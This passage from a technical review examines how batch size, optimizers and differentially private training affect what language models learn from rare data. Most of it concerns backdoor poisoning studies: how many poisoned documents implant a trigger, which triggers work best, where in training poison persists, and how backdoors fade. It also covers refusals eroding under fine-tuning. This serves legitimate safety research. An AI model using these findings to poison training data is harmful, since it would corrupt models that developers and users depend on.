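| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switch to German | 1 | up to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | not stated | 6 to 260 billion tokens | between 100 and 250 |
| Clarke and colleagues | German, learned from number lists | 128 | 100,000 examples | between 400 and 500 |
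| Pallakonda and colleagues | Unauthorized action | 32 | 795 to 3,181 examples | 750 to about 1,000 |

The counts aren't strictly comparable, because the studies use different standards for success and Clarke and colleagues reached only a modest rate at 500. In its summary, Anthropic, which took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours.

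In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn the models into agents. The planted action therefore had to survive several more stages of training and appear in a format that the poisoned documents hadn't shown. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if the action appeared in at least one of 32 attempts.

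When 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned, a backdoor triggered by a rare string worked on 10.5% of prompts in a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three seeds. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, it worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single run, even though 2,500 is ten times the number of documents that had been enough for gibberish.

The success rate also rose with model size when the amount and share of poison were fixed. With a more ordinary trigger, it was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Huang and colleagues likewise found that larger models learn rare tasks more easily.

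### How the backdoor fades

In the Pythia experiments, the backdoors' success rate fell slowly once training continued on clean data only. All the backdoors had worked almost perfectly before that, but how quickly they faded depended on how the poison had been delivered. One faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which kind of delivery produces the longest-lasting backdoor.

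They also trained a late Pythia checkpoint on five batches containing only poisoned sequences, then on clean data for the remaining 995 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, as Chang and colleagues had found for invented facts. The learning rate was near its lowest by then, which probably slowed the decline.

Clean data removed the Llama backdoor more thoroughly. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. The attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the run. Placing them at the end also worked well if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate was constant. It worked much less well when the learning rate declined, because the last training steps were then too small.

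Examples that directly contradict the backdoor removed it much faster. After Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on 100 German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate dropped below 30%. None of these tests varied the batch size, so the OLMo results are still better evidence of how batch size affects fading.

### Damage to the average loss follows another rule

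Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how much poison harms a model's predictions on clean text. They don't measure whether a backdoor works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the data, H the curvature of the clean loss at its minimum, and g the gradient of the poisoned loss at that point. If the loss surface is smooth and the minimum is well defined, poison moves the best weights by about −εH⁻¹g. Because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, it rises only with the square of this shift:

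rise in clean loss ≈ (ε²/2) × gᵀH⁻¹g

A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. But in language models similar to OLMo, Halder and colleagues measured non-integer exponents that changed with model size and training time. They show that heavy-tailed data, in which a few extreme examples carry much of the signal, can produce such exponents. In their solvable model, where a parameter q describes the tail, the exponent is 2 − 2/q when data is abundant relative to the number of dimensions, and q/(q + 2) when the two grow together. For q = 4, these are 1.5 and 0.67.

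The theory concerns poisoned documents' share of the training data, while backdoor success depends mostly on their number. The two are compatible because a backdoor changes behaviour only on inputs that clean text almost never contains. The 250 documents that produced a working backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model were too small a share of its training data to affect its average loss much.

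### A refusal has no single cue

Backdoors can be learned from a fixed number of examples, however much other data surrounds them, but there are reasons to expect rare safety data to need more. A backdoor trigger is unusually distinctive, and in these experiments it always calls for the same kind of response. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes a way of removing backdoors that relies on the observation that models generally learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones. Some clean examples are just as easy to learn, but most of the examples with the lowest loss are poisoned.

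A theory of simple classifiers helps explain what makes a trigger easy to learn. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Yaron Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) found that an attack works best when the trigger lies in the direction where clean data varies least. Clean examples provide little signal to oppose the trigger in that direction. A refusal lacks this advantage because it overlaps and conflicts with ordinary text.

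A more conspicuous cue isn't always better, though. Flynn and colleagues varied the trigger's strength α in training while keeping the poisoned share and the trigger used in testing fixed. For a squared-error loss, the classifier's response to the trigger is approximately

Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C are positive and don't depend on α. The response peaks at α = √(B/C) and then declines. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the model needs only a slight response to it. An image network showed the same rise and fall.

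Hu and colleagues likewise found that one kind of naturally occurring text was a far better trigger than a rare string. In the largest model, the natural trigger succeeded 92.7% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the rare string. The comparison is imperfect because the natural cue was part of the user's request, while the rare string was in a block of unrelated context. Still, using a rare cue is clearly not enough to make a behaviour easy to plant. This is mildly encouraging for safety data, which has to rely on ordinary cues.

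The Llama runs also included some safety data. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues added a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, and the finished models still refused such requests. But the original model already refused them before fine-tuning, so these examples only had to preserve existing behavior. The count of a few dozen to a few hundred applies to the poisoned examples, which had to create an exception to that behavior.

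## How Adam, Muon and sign-based optimizers treat rare data

In plain gradient descent, an exposure moves the weights by η/B times its gradient. Language model developers instead use optimizers that rescale gradients before applying them, usually Adam or its variant AdamW. This rescaling changes how much a rare example counts in a large batch. Moonshot and DeepSeek, which use some of the largest published batch sizes, have trained models with variants of a newer optimizer, Muon (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*).

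For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. If g is the batch's average gradient for that weight, each step computes

m = β₁ × (previous m) + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × (previous v) + (1 − β₂) × g²

change in the weight = −η × m / (√v + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. β₁ and β₂ control how quickly the averages discount past gradients. With the common values 0.9 and 0.95, the averages mostly reflect the last 10 and 20 steps, roughly. Multiplying all the gradients by ten would leave Adam's steps the same, because the factor appears in both m and √v and cancels. Adam rescales the gradient after averaging over the batch, whereas private training limits the size of each example's gradient before averaging.

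Two calculations show what this does to rare data. Both are illustrations with made-up weights and don't describe measurements on a real network.

### A weight that only rare data move

Suppose a weight has no gradient unless the batch contains a certain rare kind of example. It could be part of the embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model) of a backdoor trigger that occurs only in those examples. After earlier exposures have faded from both averages, one new exposure gives this weight the gradient g.

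In that step m is 0.1g and √v is √0.05 times g, so the weight moves 0.447 learning rates. The gradient then returns to zero, but the averages fade only gradually, and each further movement is 0.9/√0.95, or 0.923, times the one before. The total is

0.447 / (1 − 0.923) ≈ 5.8 learning rates

The weight covers half of this distance in nine steps, much like the delayed jumps that Chang and colleagues saw after each exposure to an invented fact. The total distance depends on Adam's settings. With β₂ at 0.999, PyTorch's default, it would be about 32 learning rates if the exposures were many thousands of steps apart.

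The size of g cancels out, so a lone rare example moves this weight as far in a batch of a million sequences as in a batch of 1,024. With plain gradient descent at the same learning rate, the example's effect would be almost a thousand times smaller in the larger batch.

If every batch contains such examples and their gradients agree, m and √v settle at the same size and the weight moves by the learning rate at each step. The step is the same size whether the batch contains 1 such example or 64, so when there are 64, each contributes only 1/64 of the step.

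The same formulas cover the range in between. Suppose that exposures are evenly spaced, 98 steps apart at the smallest batch size, and that the developer scales the learning rate with the square root of the batch size:

| Batch size, relative to the smallest | Gap between exposures | Movement per exposure, learning rate unchanged | Movement per exposure, square-root scaling | The same for plain gradient descent |
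|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 steps | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 14 | 7 steps | 45% | 169% | 27% |
| 98 | 1 step | 17% | 170% | 10% |

When Adam's learning rate is scaled with the square root of batch size, a larger batch increases the effect of each exposure to a rare example until every batch contains one. After that, exposures share steps. Going from 1 to 64 rare examples per batch raises the learning rate eightfold but cuts each exposure's share of a step to a sixty-fourth, so each exposure has an eighth of the effect.

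These figures assume that the rare examples all push the weight in the same direction. If their gradients disagreed, averaging more of them would give a more reliable direction, so extra examples in a batch would help more. The figures also assume that ε is negligible. In a very large batch, one example's share of the average could become so small that ε dominates the denominator, and the example's effect would then shrink with batch size again.

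### A weight shared with common data

Most of the weights involved in a refusal also respond to ordinary text. For such a weight, let the gradients of common examples have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let a rare example have gradient a. An exposure adds a/B to the batch average, while common data determine v almost entirely. The total push from one exposure is therefore about

η × (a/B) / √(μ² + σ²/B)

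When gradient noise dominates the denominator, the push is close to ηa/(σ√B). It falls as 1/√B rather than 1/B because averaging over a larger batch also reduces the noise that Adam divides by. Raising the learning rate in proportion to √B exactly offsets this decrease.

Once B passes σ²/μ², the weight's own noise scale, the denominator stops shrinking and the push falls almost in inverse proportion to the batch size. The critical batch size marks the same transition for the whole model. For example, if a weight has a noise scale of 4,096 sequences, enlarging the batch from 1,024 to 16,384 reduces the push from one exposure to an eighth, or to a half with square-root scaling of the learning rate. Plain gradient descent with square-root scaling would reduce it to a quarter.

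Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, support the square-root rule with a theorem about sign descent. This optimizer moves every weight by exactly one learning rate, up or down, according to the sign of its gradient. Adam reduces to sign descent if both of its averages have no memory. For Gaussian noise, the average movement per step in the right direction is

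η × erf(√(B/2) × |μ|/σ)

where erf is the error function, which rises in a nearly straight line from 0 and then levels off at 1. If μ is a hundredth of σ, the average movement is 0.08 learning rates at a batch size of 100, 0.31 at 1,600 and 0.89 at 25,600. The first sixteenfold enlargement nearly quadruples progress per step, as a square root would, and the second less than triples it. On a fixed amount of data, the number of steps falls sixteenfold each time, so a fourfold increase in the learning rate roughly preserves total progress only while the noise dominates.

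Interference follows a similar rule. While noise dominates, Adam's steps on a shared weight have about the same length at any batch size, and common data move the weight roughly at random. The distance it drifts grows with η times the square root of the number of steps. At a fixed learning rate, forgetting should then depend on the number of steps, which agrees with the nearly equal forgetting after 1,000 steps that Chang and colleagues found for reworded passages. If the learning rate instead scales with the square root of the batch size, the weight drifts the same distance over a given amount of data at any batch size.

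By this calculation, enlarging the batch with square-root scaling of the learning rate neither weakens nor protects what the model learns from a rare example, as long as the batch stays well below the noise scale. The Octen experiments suggest that it protects somewhat, because forgetting there followed the sum of the learning rates over training, which is smaller for larger batches under square-root scaling. Those batches may already have been large enough for common data to move the weights consistently rather than at random, which would explain the difference.

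Adam's rescaling of gradients may also support the hypothesis that a backdoor needs a certain number of separate steps. When poisoned sequences fill much of a batch, they dominate the gradients of many weights, and including five times as many may not move those weights any further. This fits the Pythia result that batches with more poisoned sequences taught the model only slightly more per step. It doesn't prove the hypothesis, because similar examples in one batch may be redundant under any optimizer. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with an optimizer that doesn't rescale gradients.

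### Rare words under gradient descent and Adam

Research on rare data and optimizers began with the question of why Adam trains language models so much better than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is plain gradient descent on random batches. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, traced much of the difference to rare words. They trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text with 512 sequences per batch and divided the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all ten.

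To rule out the possibility that rare words suffer because batches often miss them, Kunstner and colleagues repeated the comparison on smaller problems, using the whole dataset in every step. In one of these, half of the images belonged to ten ordinary digit classes with about 5,000 images each. The other half belonged to 10,240 classes with five images each, made by adding a small barcode to the digits. Gradient descent learned the barcode classes easily when trained on them alone. On the combined dataset, it learned the ten common classes and almost nothing about the rest, while Adam progressed on both halves.

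A simplified model in the paper explains why. Each class k has its own weight, whose gradient is proportional to the class's frequency πₖ. With learning rate η, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηπₖ, and the most common class limits how large η can be. If that class makes up a tenth of the data and η is 10, its error disappears in one step, but the error for a class with a frequency of one in 100,000 takes about 6,900 steps to halve. Sign descent divides the gradient by its absolute value, so πₖ cancels and the weights for both classes move at the same speed.

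Real gradients show the same imbalance. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) finds that early in training, the squared length of the gradient for a token in the output layer is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. A token 10,000 times as common as another therefore has a gradient about 100 times as long, and Adam evens out this difference.

### Why sign descent needs large batches

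*Provable Benefit of SignGD* (Yadav, Xie and Li, 2025, revised 2026) proves that sign descent has this advantage in a minimal language model. The model ignores context and learns only how often each of d tokens occurs, using one adjustable score per token. The kth most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k, as in natural language. The gradient for each score is the model's probability for that token minus the token's true frequency. For a rare token, this difference is tiny even when the model's probability is several times too high or too low.

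They show that with exact gradients and a learning rate that doesn't depend on d, the number of steps gradient descent needs to get within a small fixed distance of the best loss grows almost in proportion to d. For sign descent, the number grows only about as fast as (log d)².

With random batches, the proof requires a minimum batch size. Sign descent is guaranteed to come within a distance δ of the best loss if

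B ≥ 64 × d × log d / δ²

and d is large enough. For 10,000 tokens and δ = 0.5, this comes to about 24 million tokens per batch. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In a simulation with 10,000 tokens, sign descent did worse than SGD at batch sizes of 64 and 1,024 but better at 32,768.

Sign descent needs a large batch in this model because when a token is missing from a batch, the gradient lowers its score by a tiny amount, and sign descent turns that into a full step. If a token's frequency is one in 100,000 and the batch holds 1,024 tokens, the token appears in about 1% of batches, so its score takes roughly 99 full steps down for each step up. The steps balance only when the token appears in half of the batches, which takes about 69,000 tokens per batch. Equalizing the size of updates therefore helps rare data only if the batch is large enough to give the updates the right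 direction.

Yadav and colleagues could not extend the proof to Adam. Adam also beat gradient descent in their experiments, but the existing theory they examined gives no better guarantee for Adam than for gradient descent in this model.

### Optimizer, batch size and rarity in one experiment

Srećković and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens with SGD or Adam, using batches of 64 or 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens, and then looked at common and rare tokens separately. They tuned the learning rate and momentum for each combination, which makes this a fairer comparison than most of the batch-size tests on invented facts or backdoors.

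The larger batch widened the difference in perplexity between rare and common tokens for SGD but narrowed it for Adam. At the larger batch size, SGD did worse than Adam on every frequency group, and the gap was largest on the rarest tokens. At the smaller batch size, SGD had no such problem with rare tokens and performed about as well as Adam overall.

The result for Adam could have the same cause as the weakness of sign descent in small batches. With β₂ at 0.95, which Srećković and colleagues used throughout, the large gradient from a rare token's last appearance soon fades from Adam's running average of squared gradients. Adam then divides by a much smaller number, which magnifies the slight downward pushes from batches without the token. With larger batches, there are fewer steps between the token's appearances. A higher β₂ should also help because the average decays more slowly, and Zhang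 and colleagues cite evidence that the best β₂ rises as batches get smaller. But none of these studies tested whether this mechanism explains the rare-token result.

The experiment is encouraging for large batches with Adam, but its larger batch held only about 524,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of Kimi K2's. Rare tokens are also an imperfect stand-in for refusals. A batch may contain no refusals, but every batch contains many different rare words, and shared knowledge of grammar and spelling can help the model learn them.

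Imbalance can't fully explain Adam's advantage. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on human DNA, whose vocabulary has only five symbols used about equally often, still had about 11% higher loss with SGD than with Adam. They also repeated an image experiment by Kunstner and colleagues in which some classes were much more common than others, but used a more modern network and capped the length of the batch gradient. With these changes, about 93% of Adam's advantage disappeared, even though the classes were still imbalanced.

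Batch size had a more consistent effect. With the number of training examples fixed, larger batches shifted the advantage from SGD towards Adam on text, images, DNA and molecules. The batch size at which Adam overtook SGD varied greatly. Adam was ahead from a batch size of 1 for the DNA model, while SGD still led at 65,536 for one image network. Batch-size findings from networks trained with SGD are therefore a poor guide to language models trained with Adam.

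### How Muon equalizes directions

Adam equalizes the movement of individual weights, but a fact or a habit usually involves many weights, and common data use the same ones. Muon works on whole weight matrices instead. At each step it does the following for a matrix:

1. It adds the new gradient to a fading sum of earlier gradients.
2. It splits this sum into separate directions, each of which links one pattern in the matrix's input to one pattern in its output and has a strength. Mathematically, this is a singular value decomposition.
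3. It sets all the strengths to 1 and adds the directions back together.
4. It moves the matrix against the result, multiplied by the learning rate.

If three directions have strengths of 100, 10 and 0.1, gradient descent moves the matrix a thousand times as far along the strongest as along the weakest, while Muon moves it equally far along all three. Computing the exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so developers use a few rounds of matrix multiplication that bring the strengths to between about 0.7 and 1.3. They usually train the embeddings and the output layer with Adam.

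*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a linear model with classes of unequal frequency. Gradient descent learns each direction at a speed proportional to its strength in the data, so it learns the patterns of common classes first. A simplified version of Muon, without momentum, learns every direction at the same constant speed until that direction reaches its final value. Both methods end at the same solution, so rare classes benefit from the simplified Muon only before training converges.

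Their image experiments showed a similar pattern. In one, some classes had twenty times as many pictures as others. In another, each digit had its usual colour 99% of the time, and the network was tested on digits in the wrong colour. Muon did better on the rare cases than momentum versions of gradient descent and sign descent, mainly early in training. An early advantage could matter more for large language models, which are usually trained on each example only once or a few times and may never reach the late stage at which the methods converge.

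### Rare facts about invented people

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, tested Muon on rare facts in a language model. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on questions about 32,768 invented people, such as where someone was born or which company they worked for. The most common person had 196,608 training samples, and the 16,384 rarest had six each. The score is the share of answers whose first token was right:

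| Samples per person | Training steps | Muon | Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 2,000 | 85% | 31% | 16% |
| 96 | 5,000 | 100% | 94% | 31% |
| 96 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| 24 | 2,000 | 39% | 15% | 12% |
| 24 | 5,000 | 96% | 30% | 15% |
| 24 | 10,000 | 100% | 89% | 29% |
| 6 | 2,000 | 14% | 9% | 8% |
| 6 | 5,000 | 32% | 11% | 8% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 98% | 26% | 13% |

All three optimizers did well on the people with the most samples, so an average over the training data would hide most of this difference. By the end of training, Adam had caught up with Muon on people with 96 samples but was still far behind on those with six, though it might have caught up there too with more time.

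Wang and colleagues also trained some matrices with Muon and the rest with Adam. Accuracy on the rarest people reached 95% when they used Muon for the feed-forward layers and the parts of the attention layers that pass information on. It was 29%, little better than with Adam alone, when they used Muon only for the parts that determine which tokens to attend to. Earlier research had found that models store facts in the first set of matrices, so the gain seems to come from storing rare facts more efficiently.

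Their theory, like the Adam calculations above, compares separate and shared weights. In a one-layer model, Adam learns rare and common facts equally well if each fact uses its own weights, but it can learn some facts far less well than others if they share weights. Muon learns them evenly in both cases. However, the proof uses exact gradients and assumes that the internal patterns for different facts are at right angles. The experiment with invented people didn't vary the batch size, and it tested recall of facts rather than a general habit such as refusing.

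### Muon at large batch sizes

Measured by average loss, Muon works well with large batches. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), Essential AI compared it with AdamW, using models with up to 4 billion parameters and batches of up to 16 million tokens. AdamW always needed more tokens than Muon to reach a given loss. The ratio of AdamW's token count to Muon's stayed the same or grew as the batch size increased, even beyond the critical batch size. To reach one target loss, models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters all needed about 2 billion more tokens with AdamW.

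*Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) reports a similar trend for a 320-million-parameter model at batch sizes from 32 to 4,096. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at every size, and its lead was greater with larger batches. But with the same amount of data, both optimizers still reached a lower final loss with smaller batches.

Neither study measured rare data separately, so it is uncertain whether Muon's advantage on rare facts survives at the batch sizes that Moonshot and DeepSeek use. There is reason to expect some of it to survive, because a larger batch makes the average gradient less noisy, and if a rare kind of example has its own gradient direction, Muon gives that direction full strength however small a share of the batch those examples make up.

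But a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has at most 4,096 separate directions, and a batch of 67 million tokens contains far more patterns than that, so a single refusal may not have its own direction. If its gradient blends into directions that common text dominates, Muon will amplify those directions as a whole, and equalizing strengths across directions will do little to strengthen the refusal's contribution.

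## Private training: very large batches that limit each example's influence

Differentially private training deliberately limits what a model can learn from any one example. This weakens the effect of rare data, which Adam and Muon tend to strengthen. Private training also uses larger batches than any of the frontier runs listed earlier, but the limit comes from two other parts of the procedure, so it doesn't prove that large batches weaken the effect of rare examples.

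### Clip, sum, add noise, divide

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It draws a random batch of about B examples.
2. It computes each example's gradient separately and shortens any that is longer than a fixed limit C to length C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients.
4. It adds random noise to every entry of the sum, with a standard deviation of σC. The developer chooses σ, the noise multiplier.
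5. It divides the result by B and passes it to an optimizer such as Adam.

In one line:

noisy gradient = (1/B) × [clip(g₁) + … + clip(g_B) + noise], with clip(g) = g × min(1, C/|g|)

Adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C, however unusual the example is, and the noise hides changes of that size. The resulting guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one example. If A is the training procedure and S is any set of models it might produce, then

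P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 2, including one example in training can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

A different optimizer can't undo this protection. Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* that anything computed from the noisy gradients inherits the guarantee. With Adam and no added noise, a lone rare example could move a weight that no other example affects by about 5.8 learning rates. In DP-SGD, every weight receives noise at every step, so Adam divides each weight's update by at least about σC/B. If a clipped gradient of length C is spread evenly over a million weights and σ is 0.614, one exposure moves each weight by only about 0.0016 learning rates.

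### Why the batches have to be large

After the division by B, the noise in each entry of the gradient has a standard deviation of σC/B. If many examples' gradients point in a similar direction, their average keeps about the same length as the batch grows, so at a fixed σ the signal-to-noise ratio rises. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) reports this effect on two image datasets. Doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 raised the ratio from 0.68 to 1.75 on the easier dataset and from 0.12 to 0.20 on the harder one.

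A larger batch doesn't strengthen a single example's signal relative to the noise. The example contributes at most C to a sum with noise of σC, whatever the batch size B. A pattern found in 1% of examples contributes up to 0.01 × B × C, which grows with the batch, so large batches help private training learn what many examples have in common.

The benefit has a limit. With the number of steps fixed, a larger batch uses each example more often, so σ has to rise to preserve the guarantee. At first it rises slowly. In the regime that Gaponov and colleagues analyze, it rises in proportion to B, and the noise on the average gradient is then proportional to

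C × √(K × log(1/δ)) / (nε)

where K is the number of steps and n the number of examples in the dataset. The batch size has dropped out. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, likewise found diminishing returns from enlarging the batch without also adding data or relaxing the privacy guarantee. Even so, the best batch sizes in the experiments by Gaponov and colleagues, on a small image network and a 30-million-parameter language model, were 10 to 100 times as large as without privacy.

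### From private BERT to VaultGemma

*Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT* (Anil, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy in private training rose substantially with batch size. BERT is an older kind of language model that learns to fill in hidden words. The team trained a 340-million-parameter version on 346 million short examples, with ε = 5.36. At a batch size of about 32,000, the best run correctly guessed 38.5% of the hidden words. At about 2.1 million, accuracy reached 60.5%, compared with around 70% for ordinary training.

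Both private runs took 20,000 steps, so the large-batch run processed 64 times as many examples, counting repeats. That works out to about 2 uses of each example in the small-batch run and 121 in the large-batch run. The comparison shows that private training can make use of enormous batches, but it doesn't show that they are better when the total number of examples processed is the same.

Google used private training for the whole pretraining of VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports 100,000 training steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. That is about 530 million tokens per step, four times Trinity Large's biggest batch. The noise multiplier was 0.614, and the privacy guarantee for each sequence was ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

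The model was much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. It scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while Gemma 3 1B scored 39.8%. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of a text, the scores were 39.1% and 61.0%. The gap was larger on TriviaQA, as one would expect if private training mainly harms knowledge that few sequences contain. But Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so private training may not explain all of the difference.

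In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) compared VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture and has about twice as many parameters. They asked the models to write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported. On recent science topics, the share was 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.3% for Gemma 2. GPT-2 XL, released in 2019 before these articles existed, scored 39.1%.

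No one seems to have pretrained a larger model entirely in this way since. A talk by Sinha (2026), *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, describes Google's tools for private fine-tuning instead.

### Many similar examples can still get through

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time. If a document appears in the data several times, each copy counts separately. The standard rule for groups, which Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, takes as a starting point, turns a guarantee of (ε, δ) for one example into

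(kε, k × e^(kε) × δ)

for k examples. With VaultGemma's figures, this gives:

| Sequences in the group | ε | Factor by which an outcome can become likelier | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 20 | 490 million | 0.53 |

For groups of eleven or more sequences, δ exceeds 1 and the formula gives no guarantee. The formula is loose for DP-SGD, and Ganesh shows how to compute the exact guarantee. But even with δ unchanged, the exact ε for a group of k examples is at least k times the ε for one example.

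A rough calculation for VaultGemma compares one sequence's influence with the added noise. The 13 trillion tokens of training data make about 12.7 billion sequences, so the run used each one about four times. Each gradient is limited to C, so those uses can shift the summed gradients by at most about 4C in any one direction. Over 100,000 steps, the noise in that direction adds up to a standard deviation of 0.614C × √100,000, or about 194C, which is far more than one sequence can contribute. But k sequences that all push the same way can contribute up to 4kC, so about 48 would match the noise and about 480 would reach ten times its size. This is a best case for learning, because it assumes that every gradient reaches the limit and that the useful direction never changes.

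*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves a similar general rule. It measures privacy loss by μ, where models trained with and without an example are as hard to tell apart as two bell curves whose centers are μ apart. If the models differ by k examples, the distance becomes kμ. *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping* (2022) finds that for DP-SGD, privacy loss can grow in proportion to √k rather than k.

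A developer could therefore teach a privately trained model to refuse if enough examples show the same behaviour, but a unique red-team finding would have almost no effect. An attacker would likewise need enough similar examples. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) notes that group privacy limits attacks that use several poisoned examples, but the limit soon becomes too weak to matter as their number grows. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues would fill at least 410 of VaultGemma's sequences. By the rough calculation above, their combined influence could be up to 8.6 times as large as the noise.

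In practice, the protection can extend to more records than the formula guarantees, because the formula covers the worst case. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to classify text. DP-SGD suppressed a backdoor planted with 67 records, far more than most formal guarantees cover, but the protection weakened as the number of poisoned records grew.

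### Tests with repeated text and repeated facts

The VaultGemma Team tested verbatim memorization on about a million samples of training text. They gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even when they allowed a 10% difference, whereas every earlier Gemma model reproduced some of its samples.

A random sample consists mostly of text that appears only once or a few times. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead chose about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. The researchers could not confirm whether, or how often, the passages appeared in VaultGemma's training data. Even if they did appear, the result wouldn't contradict the guarantee,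 which provides little assurance for text with many copies. Newer audits test repeated text directly. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, recommend planting artificial secrets several times to measure how well training protects information shared by a small group.

According to Google's announcement of VaultGemma (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but it generally learns one that appears in many.

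Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must appear for GPT-2 to learn it, using invented facts that appeared between 1 and 60 times per epoch for 15 epochs. Without noise, the pretrained model learned even the facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per epoch, or 900 times in total, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none.

These counts don't apply to VaultGemma, which learned many facts at ε = 2. The invented facts add up to 580 examples per epoch. If they were the whole dataset, no batch could have been larger than that, and at ε = 13 the noise on the average gradient, relative to the clipping limit, would have been at least a thousand times VaultGemma's. The same ε can therefore involve very different amounts of noise, and a strong privacy guarantee interferes much less with learning repeated facts when the dataset and batches are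 large.

### Ordinary clipping protects no single example

Most language-model training also clips gradients, but it clips the average gradient of the whole batch. This limits the length of the step but not any one example's share of it.

Suppose a batch has 1,024 examples, and 1,023 of them have gradients of length 1 in the same direction. The last is an outlier with a gradient of length 10,000 at right angles to the others. Before clipping, the average gradient has a component of about 1 in the common direction and 9.8 in the outlier's. Clipping the average to length 1 shrinks both components by the same factor, to 0.10 and 0.99, so the outlier still determines nearly the whole step. Clipping each gradient to length 1 before averaging keeps the common component at about 1 and reduces the outlier's to 0.001.

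Clipping each example's gradient isn't enough for privacy either, because without noise the outlier still shifts the result by a definite amount, and repeated exposures can add up. A method can clip whole batches and still guarantee privacy if it adds enough noise, as *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping* shows. But if it clips a single batch as a whole to length C and adds noise of σC, the signal can't exceed C however many examples agree, so the method loses much of the benefit of large batches.

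Batch size alone provides none of this protection, because an ordinary run with 530 million tokens per step would place no fixed limit on one sequence's influence. McKenna and colleagues separated noise from batch size by training every model with batches of 1,024 examples, varying the added noise over eighteen levels, and calculating afterwards which larger batches would produce the same noise. To predict the loss, they assumed that batch size affects it mainly through this noise, and the predicted loss for VaultGemma was within 1% of the actual loss. Google did not report results for an ordinary model trained with the same batch size, so VaultGemma's weak factual knowledge can't be attributed to the batch size itself.

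## Refusals lost during ordinary fine-tuning at different batch sizes

Many companies fine-tune finished chat models on their own data. This often makes the models more willing to comply with harmful requests, even when the data is harmless. The data usually contains no refusals, so the injection gap never ends. A few studies have varied the training batch size in this kind of fine-tuning.

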